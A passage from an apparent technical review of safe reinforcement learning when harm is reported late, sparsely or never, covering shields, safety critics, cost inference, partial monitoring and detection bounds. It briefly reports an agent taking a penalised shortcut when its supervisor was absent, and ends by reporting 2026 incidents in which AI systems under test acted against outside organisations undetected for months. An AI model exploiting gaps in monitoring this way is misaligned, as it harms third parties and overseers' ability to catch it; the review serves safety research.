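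The uncertainty grows quickly with the delay. The top speed in the model is 20 metres per second. If the observation is ten seconds old, the other car could have stopped 15 metres before the crossing or could be 135 metres past it. The shielded car can then do little except stay off the crossing. In some states no action is safe for the whole forward set, so the car must avoid entering those states.

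Longer delays also make the shield harder to compute. The game for the crossing has about 1.1 million states, since each car has 51 possible positions and 21 possible speeds. Under delay, the right action depends on the pending actions as well as the last observed state. With three possible actions per half-second step and a delay of three steps, there are 27 possible sequences of pending actions for every state. To keep this manageable, the algorithm solves the game for a delay of one step, then two, and so on. A state that is lost under a short delay is also lost under a longer one, so the algorithm can discard it early. Computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of one step and 167 seconds for a delay of three.

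Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with its standard driver program modified to drive recklessly. In the crossing scenario, the shields prevented a collision in every case, over a range of starting positions and speeds. Longer delays made them brake earlier. They also switched on and off several times during a single approach, because they were designed for the worst behaviour of the other car, which often did not happen.

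A second scenario involved pedestrians who could move one metre in any direction per half-second step. A state counted as unsafe if the car was moving faster than 2 metres per second within 5 metres of a pedestrian who was closer to the crosswalk than the car. The car never entered an unsafe state, but it occasionally entered states in which the shield had no safe action available, because a grid of positions and speeds only approximates continuous motion. The proof does not cover those states.

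The caution reduced performance in a simpler test, in which a robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it and the shield had to keep them from colliding. Over 2,000 steps, the robot's average score fell from 42.5 without delay to 26.8 with a three-step delay, while the number of interventions rose from about 91 to 122.

A delay-resilient shield prevents violations during learning, which is the strongest kind of guarantee in this section. But before the first action, it needs a model of everything the surroundings might do, a precise definition of the unsafe states, and an upper limit on the delay. Other ways of handling late observations have fewer requirements but weaker guarantees, if any. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) reviews methods that add recent actions to the learner's input, give the learner a memory, predict the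 current state, or train under many different delays. It lists no safety guarantee for any of these four families, only for methods with explicit safety constraints, which it recommends combining with the others.

### Keeping a way back

Even with perfect sensors that report without delay, a system can make a failure unavoidable long before it occurs. For example, a rover can drive into a steep crater undamaged, and the problem appears only when it tries to leave. A penalty at that point comes too late to save it.

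*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) requires the learner to keep a way back to its starting state. For example, an exploration policy is safe at level 0.98 if, when exploration stops at a random time, some return policy can take over and bring the system back to its starting state with a probability of at least 98%. This probability covers both chance events and the planner's uncertainty about its surroundings, expressed as a prior distribution over possible worlds.

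The definition requires a single return policy for all the possible worlds. Suppose a rover in a valley has two ways out, north and south. One is a trap, and each is equally likely to be the safe one. A way home certainly exists, but any plan the rover chooses has only a 50% chance of success.

Second, the planner cannot average the possible worlds into one. Suppose the way home leads up a slope that the rover can either always climb or never climb, with equal probability. In the averaged world, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so a rover that keeps trying will eventually get home, but in reality there is a 50% chance that it never will.

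Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case. They solve a stricter problem instead. Their algorithm still uses the averaged world, but it subtracts a penalty for every move whose outcome is uncertain. The resulting estimate is never higher than the true probability of getting home, so any policy that passes this stricter test also meets the original requirement. The algorithm first computes the best return policy from every state, then searches for the most informative exploration policy that passes. The penalty makes the algorithm conservative, and on one small map it estimated the risk of getting stuck at twice the true value.

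They also simulated a rover on a real stretch of Martian terrain, 2 kilometres by 1. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb only 5 degrees. Instructions from Earth take 16.6 minutes to arrive, during which a rover at top speed covers about 20 metres, so it has to judge for itself where it can safely go. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much each method reduced the uncertainty of the height map in 15,000 steps:

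| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 requirement to the averaged world, without the penalty for uncertainty, did just as badly. The rover learned most under a setting that allowed a risk of up to 30% that it would never get home.

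This method caps the probability of irreversible failure during learning at a chosen level, as long as the prior belief is accurate. In the Mars simulation, that belief came from satellite height maps with one-metre resolution. The rover also has to learn about terrain before driving onto it, and the simulated rover did this by measuring heights from a distance. The method does not protect a learner that can discover what a state is like only by entering it. As with SafeOpt, the guarantee covers only the dangers that the model includes.

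### Predicting failure from past failures

Without a model or a map, a learner can still estimate danger from experience. A safety critic is a function, usually a neural network, that estimates how likely an action in a given state is to lead to failure later. During training, high estimates spread backwards from each failure, first to the action just before it, then to the action before that, because it led to a dangerous state. After enough failures, the critic can detect danger several steps ahead.

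Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train such a critic to overestimate danger. Besides fitting the critic to recorded failures, the training raises its risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data, so actions with little evidence behind them look more dangerous. Before each step, the program samples up to 100 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if that estimate is above the intended threshold.

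Their main theorem limits the probability of failure after every update of the policy. Let χ be the failure probability that the user allows per episode. With high probability, the new policy's failure probability is at most

χ + ζ − H·Δ + √(2κ)·H(H − 1)·e.

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, which shrinks as the learner collects more data. H is roughly the number of steps the critic looks ahead, Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the danger, and κ is a cap on how much one update may change the policy. Finally, e is the largest value, across all states, of the average change in failure risk when the new policy chooses the next action.

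For example, with H = 100 and κ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times e. Even if e is only 0.001, the term is 1.4, and an upper limit above 1 on a probability is uninformative. To cancel this term, the critic has to overestimate the danger by about 0.014 on average. The guarantee therefore depends on both the critic's deliberate pessimism and the cap on each update.

The researchers tested the method on simulated robots that had to avoid traps, push a block without toppling it or letting it leave a marked area, or walk on four legs. It had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods and earned similar rewards. With χ set to zero, quite a few failures still occurred early in training, when the critic was inaccurate. The average number of failures per episode fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. They also prove that total failures grow at most with the square root of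 the number of steps if the limit becomes stricter over time in the right way.

A safety critic lowers the number of violations during learning but does not eliminate them, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge. A learner whose only safety signal is failure has to fail a few times to learn what is unsafe. The method needs no model and no known safe region, although the walking robot started from a controller that could already stand still.

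The critic's horizon, H, limits how well the method handles late harm. With H = 100, each further step reduces the weight of a failure by 1%. A failure 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, but one 1,000 steps away keeps only 0.004%, so the critic rates an action that leads to it as almost harmless. A larger H helps, but the last term of the bound grows roughly with the square of H.

The method also assumes that a failure is known immediately. In the experiments, a failure ended the episode at once. The threshold for each round depends on the previous round's failure rate and gets stricter as that rate approaches χ. Late reports would make that rate look too low, so the threshold would be too loose.

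### Dividing one verdict among many steps

Sometimes the only safety signal is a single label for the whole episode. Suppose a robot picks up a glass, speeds up across a room, turns sharply, slows down, and sets the glass down. A supervisor then finds that the glass is cracked and labels the episode a violation. The robot has to learn which of the five actions to avoid, but the label doesn't distinguish between them.

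The simplest answer is to label every step in an unsafe segment of an episode as unsafe and use other episodes to correct the wrong labels. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives each step the same label as its segment, then trains a classifier to identify steps that occur more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. If a robot sets down a glass in 60 unsafe episodes and 40 safe ones, the classifier counts this harmless action as unsafe. Such errors become rarer with enough varied data, and they always mark safe steps as unsafe. The method still requires a limit on total cost.

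*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) drops this requirement. It assumes that later actions cannot undo a violation, so the probability that an episode is still free of violations can never rise. A neural network reads the episode step by step, each time multiplying this probability by a factor between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the factors until their product matches the verdicts. If sharp turns are much more common in rejected episodes than in accepted ones, they get a low factor.

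Suppose the factors for the five steps are 1, 0.9, 0.3, 1 and 1. The estimated probability of no violation is 1.00 after the first step, 0.90 after the second, and 0.27 from the third step on. TraCeS uses the negative logarithm of each factor as the cost of that step, which turns the product of the factors into a sum of costs. The sharp turn has a cost of −ln 0.3 = 1.20, the speeding up has a cost of 0.11, and the other steps have a cost of 0.

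The user chooses what share of episodes must be acceptable, for example 90%. The budget for the average cost per episode is then −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The robot's trip cost about twelve times that. If the network's estimates are right, a policy that stays within this budget meets the 90% requirement.

In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) use subtraction to divide an episode's verdict among its steps. After each step, their network predicts the cost of the whole episode, where 0 means safe and 1 means a violation. The cost of a step is how much the prediction rises. If the final prediction differs from the actual verdict, the last step receives the difference. To compare the two methods, suppose this network makes matching predictions of 0, 0.10, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.73. The verdict was 1, so the last step receives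 the remaining 0.27.

| Step | Estimated probability of no violation so far | Cost in TraCeS | Cost in Redistribution-based Cost Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Picks up the glass | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Speeds up | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 3. Turns sharply | 0.27 | 1.20 | 0.63 |
| 4. Slows down | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Sets the glass down | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Total | | 1.31 | 1.00 |

Both methods assign most of the cost to the sharp turn. Redistribution-based Cost Inference also assigns some to the last step, but only because the prediction was imperfect. This correction ensures that the costs always add up to the original verdict. Every policy therefore has the same expected total cost as before, and the best policy within the budget stays the same however bad the predictions are. If the network always predicted 0, the last step would receive the whole cost, and the learner would face the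 same delayed cost it started with.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on twelve tasks in which simulated robots circled an area or ran under speed or boundary limits. Each unsafe step added a cost of 1, and an episode was a violation if its total cost exceeded 25. TraCeS was not given the costs or the limit. Its final policies had average costs between 11.3 and 24.7, whereas a simpler method with the same information exceeded the limit on seven tasks. With only 1,000 labelled episodes per task, TraCeS still stayed within the limit on average. Several averages were so close to 25 that individual runs probably exceeded it. Chirra and colleagues' method, which was told the limit, met it on seven of the eight tasks on which it was tested.

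In these tests, the researchers labelled the episode so far every 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task. This narrows down when the violation happened more than a single verdict at the end would. A small experiment with a human judge used one verdict for each 150-step episode, in which a simulated two-legged runner had to stay upright. Each method learned from 100 verdicts per run. The runner stayed upright in 67% of test episodes with TraCeS, 50% with Chirra and colleagues' method, and 33% with the simpler method. With 30 test episodes per method, this is only weak evidence.

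TraCeS reduces violations over the course of training but does not prevent them. In the training curves, policies start outside the limit and gradually come within it. In the main experiments, the network had already learned from a set of labelled episodes before this training began. When the researchers skipped this step on four tasks, the final policies still met the limit but mostly earned less reward.

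TraCeS also needs new verdicts as the policy changes, because the network may misjudge behaviour that was not in its training data. Late verdicts are less useful for this, because a verdict that takes a month to arrive trains the network on the behaviour of a month-old policy.

Gelo and colleagues avoid this problem by learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes. They tested their method on highway driving and on a robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a hazardous region, with 5,000 episodes for each. A program stopped each recording at the first unsafe step, so the label marked when the violation happened but not which earlier actions had led to it. On the highway, the method's danger estimates rose gradually as the car approached other traffic. When the learner used only the original label, nearly all the estimated danger was at the point of violation.

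The method reduced violations roughly fivefold, with no statistically significant loss of reward on the highway. It also held up better than the alternatives when the researchers moved the stop labels by up to 15 steps or reversed the verdicts on 20% of episodes. However, part of this success depended on knowing the violation rates promptly. The researchers trained policies with five different budgets and reported the one with the fewest violations, which they could not have done if violation reports had been late or missing.

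The learner causes no violations during training because it takes no actions, but the policies that produced the recordings ignored safety and had already caused violations. In a simulator, those violations do no harm. Outside a simulator, the method is useful mainly when an accident record already exists. Gelo and colleagues also warn that the method finds statistical associations, not causes. If the robot in the example always slowed down after a sharp turn, the method could assign some of the blame to slowing down, and the robot might learn to avoid the one action that made the trip safer.

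### Why the penalty lags behind the policy

Once every step has a cost, most algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the cost multiplied by a factor λ. They raise λ when the measured cost is over the limit and lower it when the cost is under. While λ is zero, there is no penalty, and the learner optimizes only for reward.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* why the penalty weight λ reacts late. For a fixed policy, the exact solution sets λ to zero when the cost is below the budget and to its maximum when the cost is above it, so λ jumps as soon as the cost crosses the budget. A common remedy makes λ grow smoothly with the size of the excess, but λ still stays at zero until a violation has occurred. If the cost estimates are also late, the policy has already changed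 by the time the penalty begins.

Suppose the budget is 25 and the policy's true cost rises by 5 with every update. With prompt measurements, the penalty begins when the cost reaches 30. If the measurements are two updates old, the penalty begins only when the true cost reaches 40. The penalty also remains too high after the policy has returned to the budget, because the old measurements still show an excess. The cost can then swing above and below the budget.

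Yu and colleagues' method starts penalising a policy before its average cost reaches the budget. It adds the average cost of recent episodes to a second average that gives more weight to episodes with high rewards, and applies a penalty when the sum exceeds the budget. Training makes rewarding behaviour more common, so the second average gives some indication of the policy's future cost. With a budget of 25, an ordinary average of 15 and a weighted average of 12 add up to 27, so the method applies a small penalty even though the policy is still well within budget. If all episodes cost the same, the penalty begins when that cost passes half the budget.

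They compared this with a standard penalty method on simulated robots with a cost limit of 25. The share of training updates with an average cost above the limit fell from 38.7% to 6.7% for a four-legged robot and from 41.7% to 13.0% for a two-legged walker. The early start explains only part of the improvement, because a variant that always began at half the budget, without adapting to the current costs, still exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates on the four-legged robot.

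This method, too, only lowers violations during learning. It needs no model or earlier data, but it needs the cost of every recent episode. The main experiments calculated each new penalty from the costs of the latest batch of episodes, so they show that the method reduces the lag within the algorithm, but not how it handles late measurements. The example above gives a rough idea of the effect of late measurements. If all episodes cost the same, the penalty begins once the measured cost exceeds 12.5, which first happens at a reading of 15. If measurements are two updates old, the true cost is by then 25, exactly at the limit. If they are three updates old, it is already 30.

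## Can a learner stay safe when a violation is never observed?

If violations never produce a signal, more trials cannot teach a learner which actions cause them. The learner can stay safe only by avoiding every action that might cause a violation, or by using knowledge from a source other than its own trials. The methods for late costs do not apply here because they all use a signal that eventually arrives, whether from a sensor, a failure or a supervisor's verdict.

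Suppose an AI system under test can use an online tool. In one possible world, the tool is harmless. In another, every use passes confidential data to an outsider who never reveals having it. The logs, alarms and reports are identical in both worlds. A learner can base its decisions only on what it has observed, plus perhaps some random numbers. Before its first choice it has the same information in both worlds, so it uses the tool with the same probability in both. The result also looks the same, so the same reasoning applies to the second choice and every later one.

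The learner therefore uses the tool equally often in both worlds. If it must never cause a violation in the harmful world, it can never use the tool in the harmless world either. If the user accepts a 5% risk of any violation over the whole run, the learner may use the tool in at most 5% of runs, however many trials a run contains. SafeOpt avoids this problem because a setting with a negative margin must have close neighbours with small margins, which the learner can measure.

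### Learning about one action from another

Harm that is invisible when it happens may still show up in some other way. The theory of partial monitoring studies when this is enough. In each round, the learner picks an action and the environment picks an outcome. Two tables, which the learner knows in advance, give the loss and the feedback for each combination. The learner sees only the feedback. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, illustrate this with a simple spam filter:

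| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Feedback if spam | Feedback if not spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark as spam | 0 | 1 | None | None |
| Mark as not spam | 1 | 0 | None | None |
| Answer "don't know" | c | c | "Spam" | "Not spam" |

A wrong guess costs 1, but the filter never finds out that it was wrong. It learns the truth only when it answers "don't know", at a price of c. As before, regret is the extra loss compared with always taking the best single action. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, proved that almost all games with two outcomes fall into one of four classes, and Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification for all games with finitely many actions and outcomes:

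| Class | Lowest achievable regret over n rounds | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | c = 0 |
| Easy | About √n | c above 0 and up to 1/2 |
| Hard | About n^(2/3) | c above 1/2 |
| Hopeless | Proportional to n | No "don't know" option |

The class of the problem depends on c, the loss for answering "don't know". When about half of the emails are spam, either guess is wrong about half the time. If c is at most 1/2, "don't know" is then no worse than guessing, so the filter can get labels with little or no extra loss when it most needs them. If c is above 1/2, asking for a label always has a higher expected loss than the better guess. Asking for m labels adds a loss proportional to m and reveals the share of spam to within about 1/√m, which leaves a loss of about n/√m on the other emails. The two losses balance when m is about n^(2/3).

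Without the "don't know" option, the filter can't distinguish a stream of pure spam from one with no spam. If each stream has n emails, any sequence of guesses has a combined loss of n over the two streams, so it loses at least n/2 on one of them. Over a million emails, ignoring constant factors, regret is about 1,000 in the easy class and 10,000 in the hard class. In the hopeless class, it is a fixed share of the million.

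Antos and colleagues also describe a game that is closer to a safety problem. An orchard can sell an apple without checking it, or taste it and lose the sale. Selling a rotten apple or tasting a healthy one incurs a loss of 1, and only tasting reveals whether the apple was rotten. The game is easy, even though the orchard never finds out which of the apples it sold were rotten. A laboratory could likewise closely inspect some of its tests to estimate how much harm it misses in the others.

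Low regret is a much weaker goal than safety. With a regret of about √n, an orchard selling a million apples may sell on the order of a thousand more rotten ones than it had to. The learner also needs to know both tables, so it must know beforehand which action would reveal the harm. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) left open a full classification for continuous sets of actions, such as the settings of a drone controller.

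### Rewards that a monitor can hide

Partial monitoring treats each round separately. A monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, extends the idea to reinforcement learning, where one action changes the situation for the next. It adds a monitor, a separate process with its own states and actions that determines whether the learner sees the reward. The monitor could be a supervisor who comes and goes, or sensors that cover only some rooms. At each step, the learner observes either the true reward or a blank, written ⊥. Hidden rewards still count toward the total the learner should maximise. Safety violations can be represented as negative rewards.

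The theory assumes that the monitor is truthful, meaning it may hide a reward but never shows a false one. This is a strong assumption for safety. In Leike and colleagues' toy world, the agent received no penalty for its shortcut when the supervisor was away, so the shortcut appeared harmless. If the agent had received a blank instead, it could at least have registered that the penalty was unknown. A laboratory that hears nothing after a test may likewise record "no harm" when it should record "unknown".

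Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call a problem solvable if at least one policy is optimal under all the reward functions that the learner cannot tell apart, and unsolvable otherwise. In the extreme case, which they call hopeless, any policy could be optimal, for example because the learner never sees a reward.

A standard learner can fail even when the problem is solvable. Many algorithms explore by assuming that untried actions are very good and correcting that estimate when they observe the reward. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this fails in a corridor with a small coin nearby on the left and a large coin far away on the right. The learner can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which gives a negative reward. An optimistic learner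 expects both coins to be equally valuable, so it takes the closer one and skips the button. Because it sees no reward, it never corrects its estimate and keeps taking the closer coin.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) introduced an algorithm that also handles unsolvable problems. It builds a model of the environment and the monitor, and alternates between "optimize" and "observe" episodes. In an optimize episode, it is optimistic about rewards it has observed only a few times, but gives any reward it has never observed the lowest possible value. In an observe episode, it ignores the value of rewards and goes where it might observe one for the first time.

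To choose where to go, the algorithm calculates an upper limit on the probability that a reward will appear after N attempts have all returned a blank. This limit is 1 − e^(−β/N), where the constant β sets the confidence level. If β is 3, the limit is 26% after 10 blanks and 0.3% after 1,000. The algorithm therefore gradually stops looking for rewards that never appear and keeps its worst-case assumption about them. The resulting policy is minimax-optimal, meaning it is the best policy for the worst world consistent with everything the learner could ever observe.

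Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy is close to this optimum in all but a limited number of steps. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If a monitor reveals rewards 5% of the time instead of always, the limit is 20 times higher. They also show that, for a simpler problem, no algorithm can substantially improve on this dependence.

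The researchers tested the algorithm on a grid with a treasure worth 1 point, a snake that carried a 10-point penalty, and several cells with a 10-point penalty that was always hidden. The learner could switch on a monitor for a penalty of 0.2 points per step. The algorithm learned to reach the treasure while avoiding the snake and the hidden penalties. The best earlier method kept entering the penalty cells because it had started with random estimates of their value and nothing corrected them. When the monitor worked only 5% of the time, the new algorithm still found the right policy, but much more slowly. It needed about 30% fewer steps if the researchers told it how the monitor worked. It did better than the earlier method on 43 of 48 benchmark problems and about equally well on the other five.

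The final policy is good, but the learner does not explore safely. It doesn't know at first which rewards are permanently hidden, so it deliberately tries actions with unknown outcomes, including those that turn out to be harmful. Under the two-worlds argument, a safe learner could not make these attempts. Pessimism worked well on the grid because the hidden rewards were the worst possible. If one of the cells with hidden rewards had contained a second treasure, the learner would have avoided it too.

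### When the state is hidden but the cost is known

A hidden state is a different problem from a hidden cost. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the learner doesn't know exactly which state it is in. It has a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates this belief with every observation. Such models usually assume that the learner knows the cost of each action in each state, so it can calculate an action's expected cost by averaging over its belief, without ever observing the cost itself.

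A constrained POMDP is a POMDP with a limit on the expected total cost. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that can leave a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, which would add a cost of 10 for wheel damage. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected cost is 5, and the rover's sensor identifies the terrain correctly 80% of the time.

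If the sensor indicates rocks, the probability that tunnel A is rocky rises to 0.8 and the expected cost to 8. The rover should then take tunnel B, but the optimal policy for a constrained POMDP still takes tunnel A. The sensor indicates rocks only half the time, and the expected cost is 2 the other half, so the average is (8 + 2)/2 = 5, exactly at the limit. The low expected cost in one case offsets the high expected cost in the other, even though the rover has the sensor reading before it enters the tunnel. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

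Their solution reapplies the limit after each observation, counting both the expected cost so far and the expected cost still to come. The rover then takes tunnel A only if the sensor indicates no rocks. Violations can still occur, because after a favourable reading there is a 20% chance that the tunnel is rocky and the actual cost is 10, twice the limit. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over a chosen percentage of cases, taken from the worst. For this tunnel, the average over the worst 20% of cases is 10, compared with 2 over all cases.

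Shields offer a guarantee that does not depend on averages. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that tracks every state the system could be in and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. Shields against delayed observations follow the same rule, but here the uncertainty comes from limited sensors. The shield doesn't need the probabilities of events, but its guarantee holds only if its model includes every transition that can really happen. In the experiments, learners without a shield made unsafe choices even when they had the list of possible states, and sometimes did so even after training.

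The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of positions. An eight-by-eight grid has 64 positions, which can be combined in about 18 billion billion ways. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide such a model into parts and compute a shield for each. A quarter of the grid, not counting the cells along its border, has only 65,535 combinations. This let them protect learners in environments about a hundred times larger than before.

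When the state is hidden, a learner may also have to seek out information to stay safe. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, tested a robot that didn't know its starting position and could locate itself only by bumping into walls. Until it had located itself, it could not be sure of avoiding the forbidden areas. Their method limits the probability of a violation over a whole period, whereas earlier methods of this kind limited it only at each moment.

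All of these methods need observations that differ between safe and unsafe states. If the rover's sensor were right only half the time, its readings would leave the probability of rocks at 50%, though the rover would still know that the penalty for rocks is 10. In the online tool example, the learner knows exactly which action it took but not whether that action causes harm, so a better estimate of its own situation would not help.

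### What a clean record shows when detection is imperfect

Many violations are neither always visible nor always invisible. As before, suppose that each test independently causes a violation with probability p, and let q be the detection probability. If there are no false alarms, a test produces a report with probability pq. The probability that n tests produce no reports is therefore

(1 − pq)ⁿ.

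*Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* uses the same calculation for disease surveys, where q is the sensitivity of the diagnostic test.

To find the highest violation rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 0.05. For large n, the solution is pq ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The upper bound on the violation rate is therefore

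p ≤ 3/(nq).

With perfect detection, this is the "rule of three", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes as a standard tool in drug safety, with a history in the medical literature going back to 1975. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the upper limit for its frequency is 0.1%. With imperfect detection, 3,000 clean tests show much less:

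| Detection probability q | 95% upper bound on the violation rate after 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 100% |
| 0 | No bound |

At q = 0.001, the record gives no useful bound, because there would be a 5% chance of no reports even if every test had caused a violation. At q = 0.1, the laboratory would need 30,000 clean tests to bring the bound back down to 0.1%. At q = 0, no number of tests is enough. If reports can be late, n includes only tests run long enough ago for a report to have arrived.

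The detection probability q cannot be determined from clean tests alone, because the chance of a clean record depends only on the product of q and the violation rate p. A violation rate of 0.1% with perfect detection and a rate of 1% with 10% detection both give a 5% chance of 3,000 clean tests. More clean tests would lower the plausible values of pq but would not show whether p or q was small. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, therefore advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a study with no reported harm.

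Even a record with some detections may not separate the two. *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* compares two imaginary landscapes. In one, birds live at 50% of sites, and each visit to an occupied site detects them with probability 0.8. In the other, birds live at 80% of sites, but the detection probability at most of these sites is close to either 0 or 1. With two visits per site, a survey of either landscape would detect birds on both visits at about 32% of sites, on one visit at 16%, and on neither at 52%. A researcher who assumed equal detection everywhere would conclude that 50% of sites were occupied in both landscapes.

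The value of q therefore has to come from cases where the truth is known independently. *Using areas of known occupancy to identify sources of variation* reports visits to territories where white-headed vultures were already known to be breeding. The average visit had a 20.7% chance of detecting the birds. From this, the paper calculates that an observer needs 13 visits without a sighting to be 95% confident that a territory is empty.

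A laboratory can similarly estimate q by planting violations and counting how many are noticed. If 10 out of 100 are noticed, the best estimate of q is 0.1, but the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.055. The bound after 3,000 clean tests would then be 1.8% instead of 1%. The planted violations must also be as hard to notice as real ones. If half of all real violations are obvious and the other half leave no trace, a laboratory that plants only obvious ones will measure q as 1 when it is really 0.5, and it will have no evidence about the violations that leave no trace.

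### What can replace observation

Prior knowledge can replace observation if it rules out the harmful world. The rover had prior information about what rocks would do to its wheels, and the shield had a complete list of possible transitions. In the online tool example, an engineer could check the code and confirm that the tool sends no data to outsiders. The learner could then use the tool without a safety signal, but its safety would depend on the engineer being right, which the learner could not test through its own trials.

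Another substitute is a proxy, something measurable that goes along with the harm. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained a simulated robot to water eight plants on a grid. It earned a point for watering a dry plant and lost one for overwatering, but it saw these rewards only if it gave up 0.2 points to be monitored. A neural network learned from the monitored steps to predict rewards and estimate the missing ones. With these estimates, the robot soon watered the plants properly without requesting monitoring. When the researchers instead set each missing reward to zero, unmonitored watering appeared to earn nothing, and the robot kept requesting monitoring.

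Such predictions led to nearly optimal behaviour even in some problems that are formally unsolvable. These problems are unsolvable because the formal definition allows an unmonitored plant to differ from the others in any way, but the network assumes that similar plants have similar needs. If this assumption is wrong, the robot may do harm because of a confident but false prediction. To reduce this risk, Mohammedalamen and Bowling train several networks and choose a policy that does well according to the most pessimistic of them. This makes the robot cautious where the networks disagree, but it doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. A proxy can also fail because it measures the wrong thing, as happened when Berkenkamp and colleagues used tracking error as the drone's only safety constraint.

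The learner can also ask a more knowledgeable mentor for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that never observes how safe its actions are. In each round, it sees an input, such as a description of a patient, and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. If it asks, it sees what the mentor would do and does the same. It gets no other feedback. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the learner's.

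The learner can apply the mentor's advice to similar cases. If it reuses the mentor's action from one input on another, the probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the right action by at most L times the distance between the inputs. This bound plays the same role as SafeOpt's limit on how fast the safety margin can change.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm works in general. If the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help shrinks to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, so catastrophe is almost certain even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, and the right action may differ from one section to the next. Suppose there are two actions, 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the learner asks only 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. With L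 = 1, each wrong guess has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but after about 450,000 wrong guesses, the chance of having avoided one is only about 0.001%.

The situation improves if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. The algorithm then keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks for help at random from time to time, and also whenever the current input is too far from every earlier one for which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the distance rule keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. For two actions and T rounds, the expected regret is at most of the order of

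(d·L/σ) · T^(−1/(2m+1)) · log T,

where m is the number of features that describe an input, and d measures the complexity of the policy class. The factor σ measures how evenly the inputs are spread, and drops out for the simplest policy classes. The total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's own therefore approaches zero as T grows, which is much stronger than a falling average risk per round. The share of rounds with a question also approaches zero.

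Both can take a very long time. With one feature and a million rounds, T^(−1/3) is 0.01, and the learner asks on the order of T^(5/6), or 100,000, questions. With ten features, leaving out constants and logarithms, the factor is about 0.52 and the learner asks in roughly 70% of rounds. The bound on regret is then above 1 unless the constants are small, so it guarantees nothing. Halving that factor of 0.52 would take about two million times as many rounds.

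The guarantee also depends on the mentor, because the learner becomes only about as safe as the person it asks. The learner doesn't need to observe any harm, but the mentor must know which actions are safe and answer before the learner acts. A doctor, for example, can advise on a drug because others have recorded what it does to patients. If nobody has ever been able to observe the harm, the mentor can't tell from experience whether the action is safe either, and needs some other reason to believe that it is.

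## How long did unsafe actions in the AI tests of 2026 go unnoticed?

In the incidents that became public in 2026, AI systems under test acted against real outside organisations, and the people responsible took between a few days and about seven months to find out. The UK AI Security Institute found out fastest, within three days. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took longest, learning in August of a break-in from January. In several cases someone had seen signs of trouble earlier but had not understood them.

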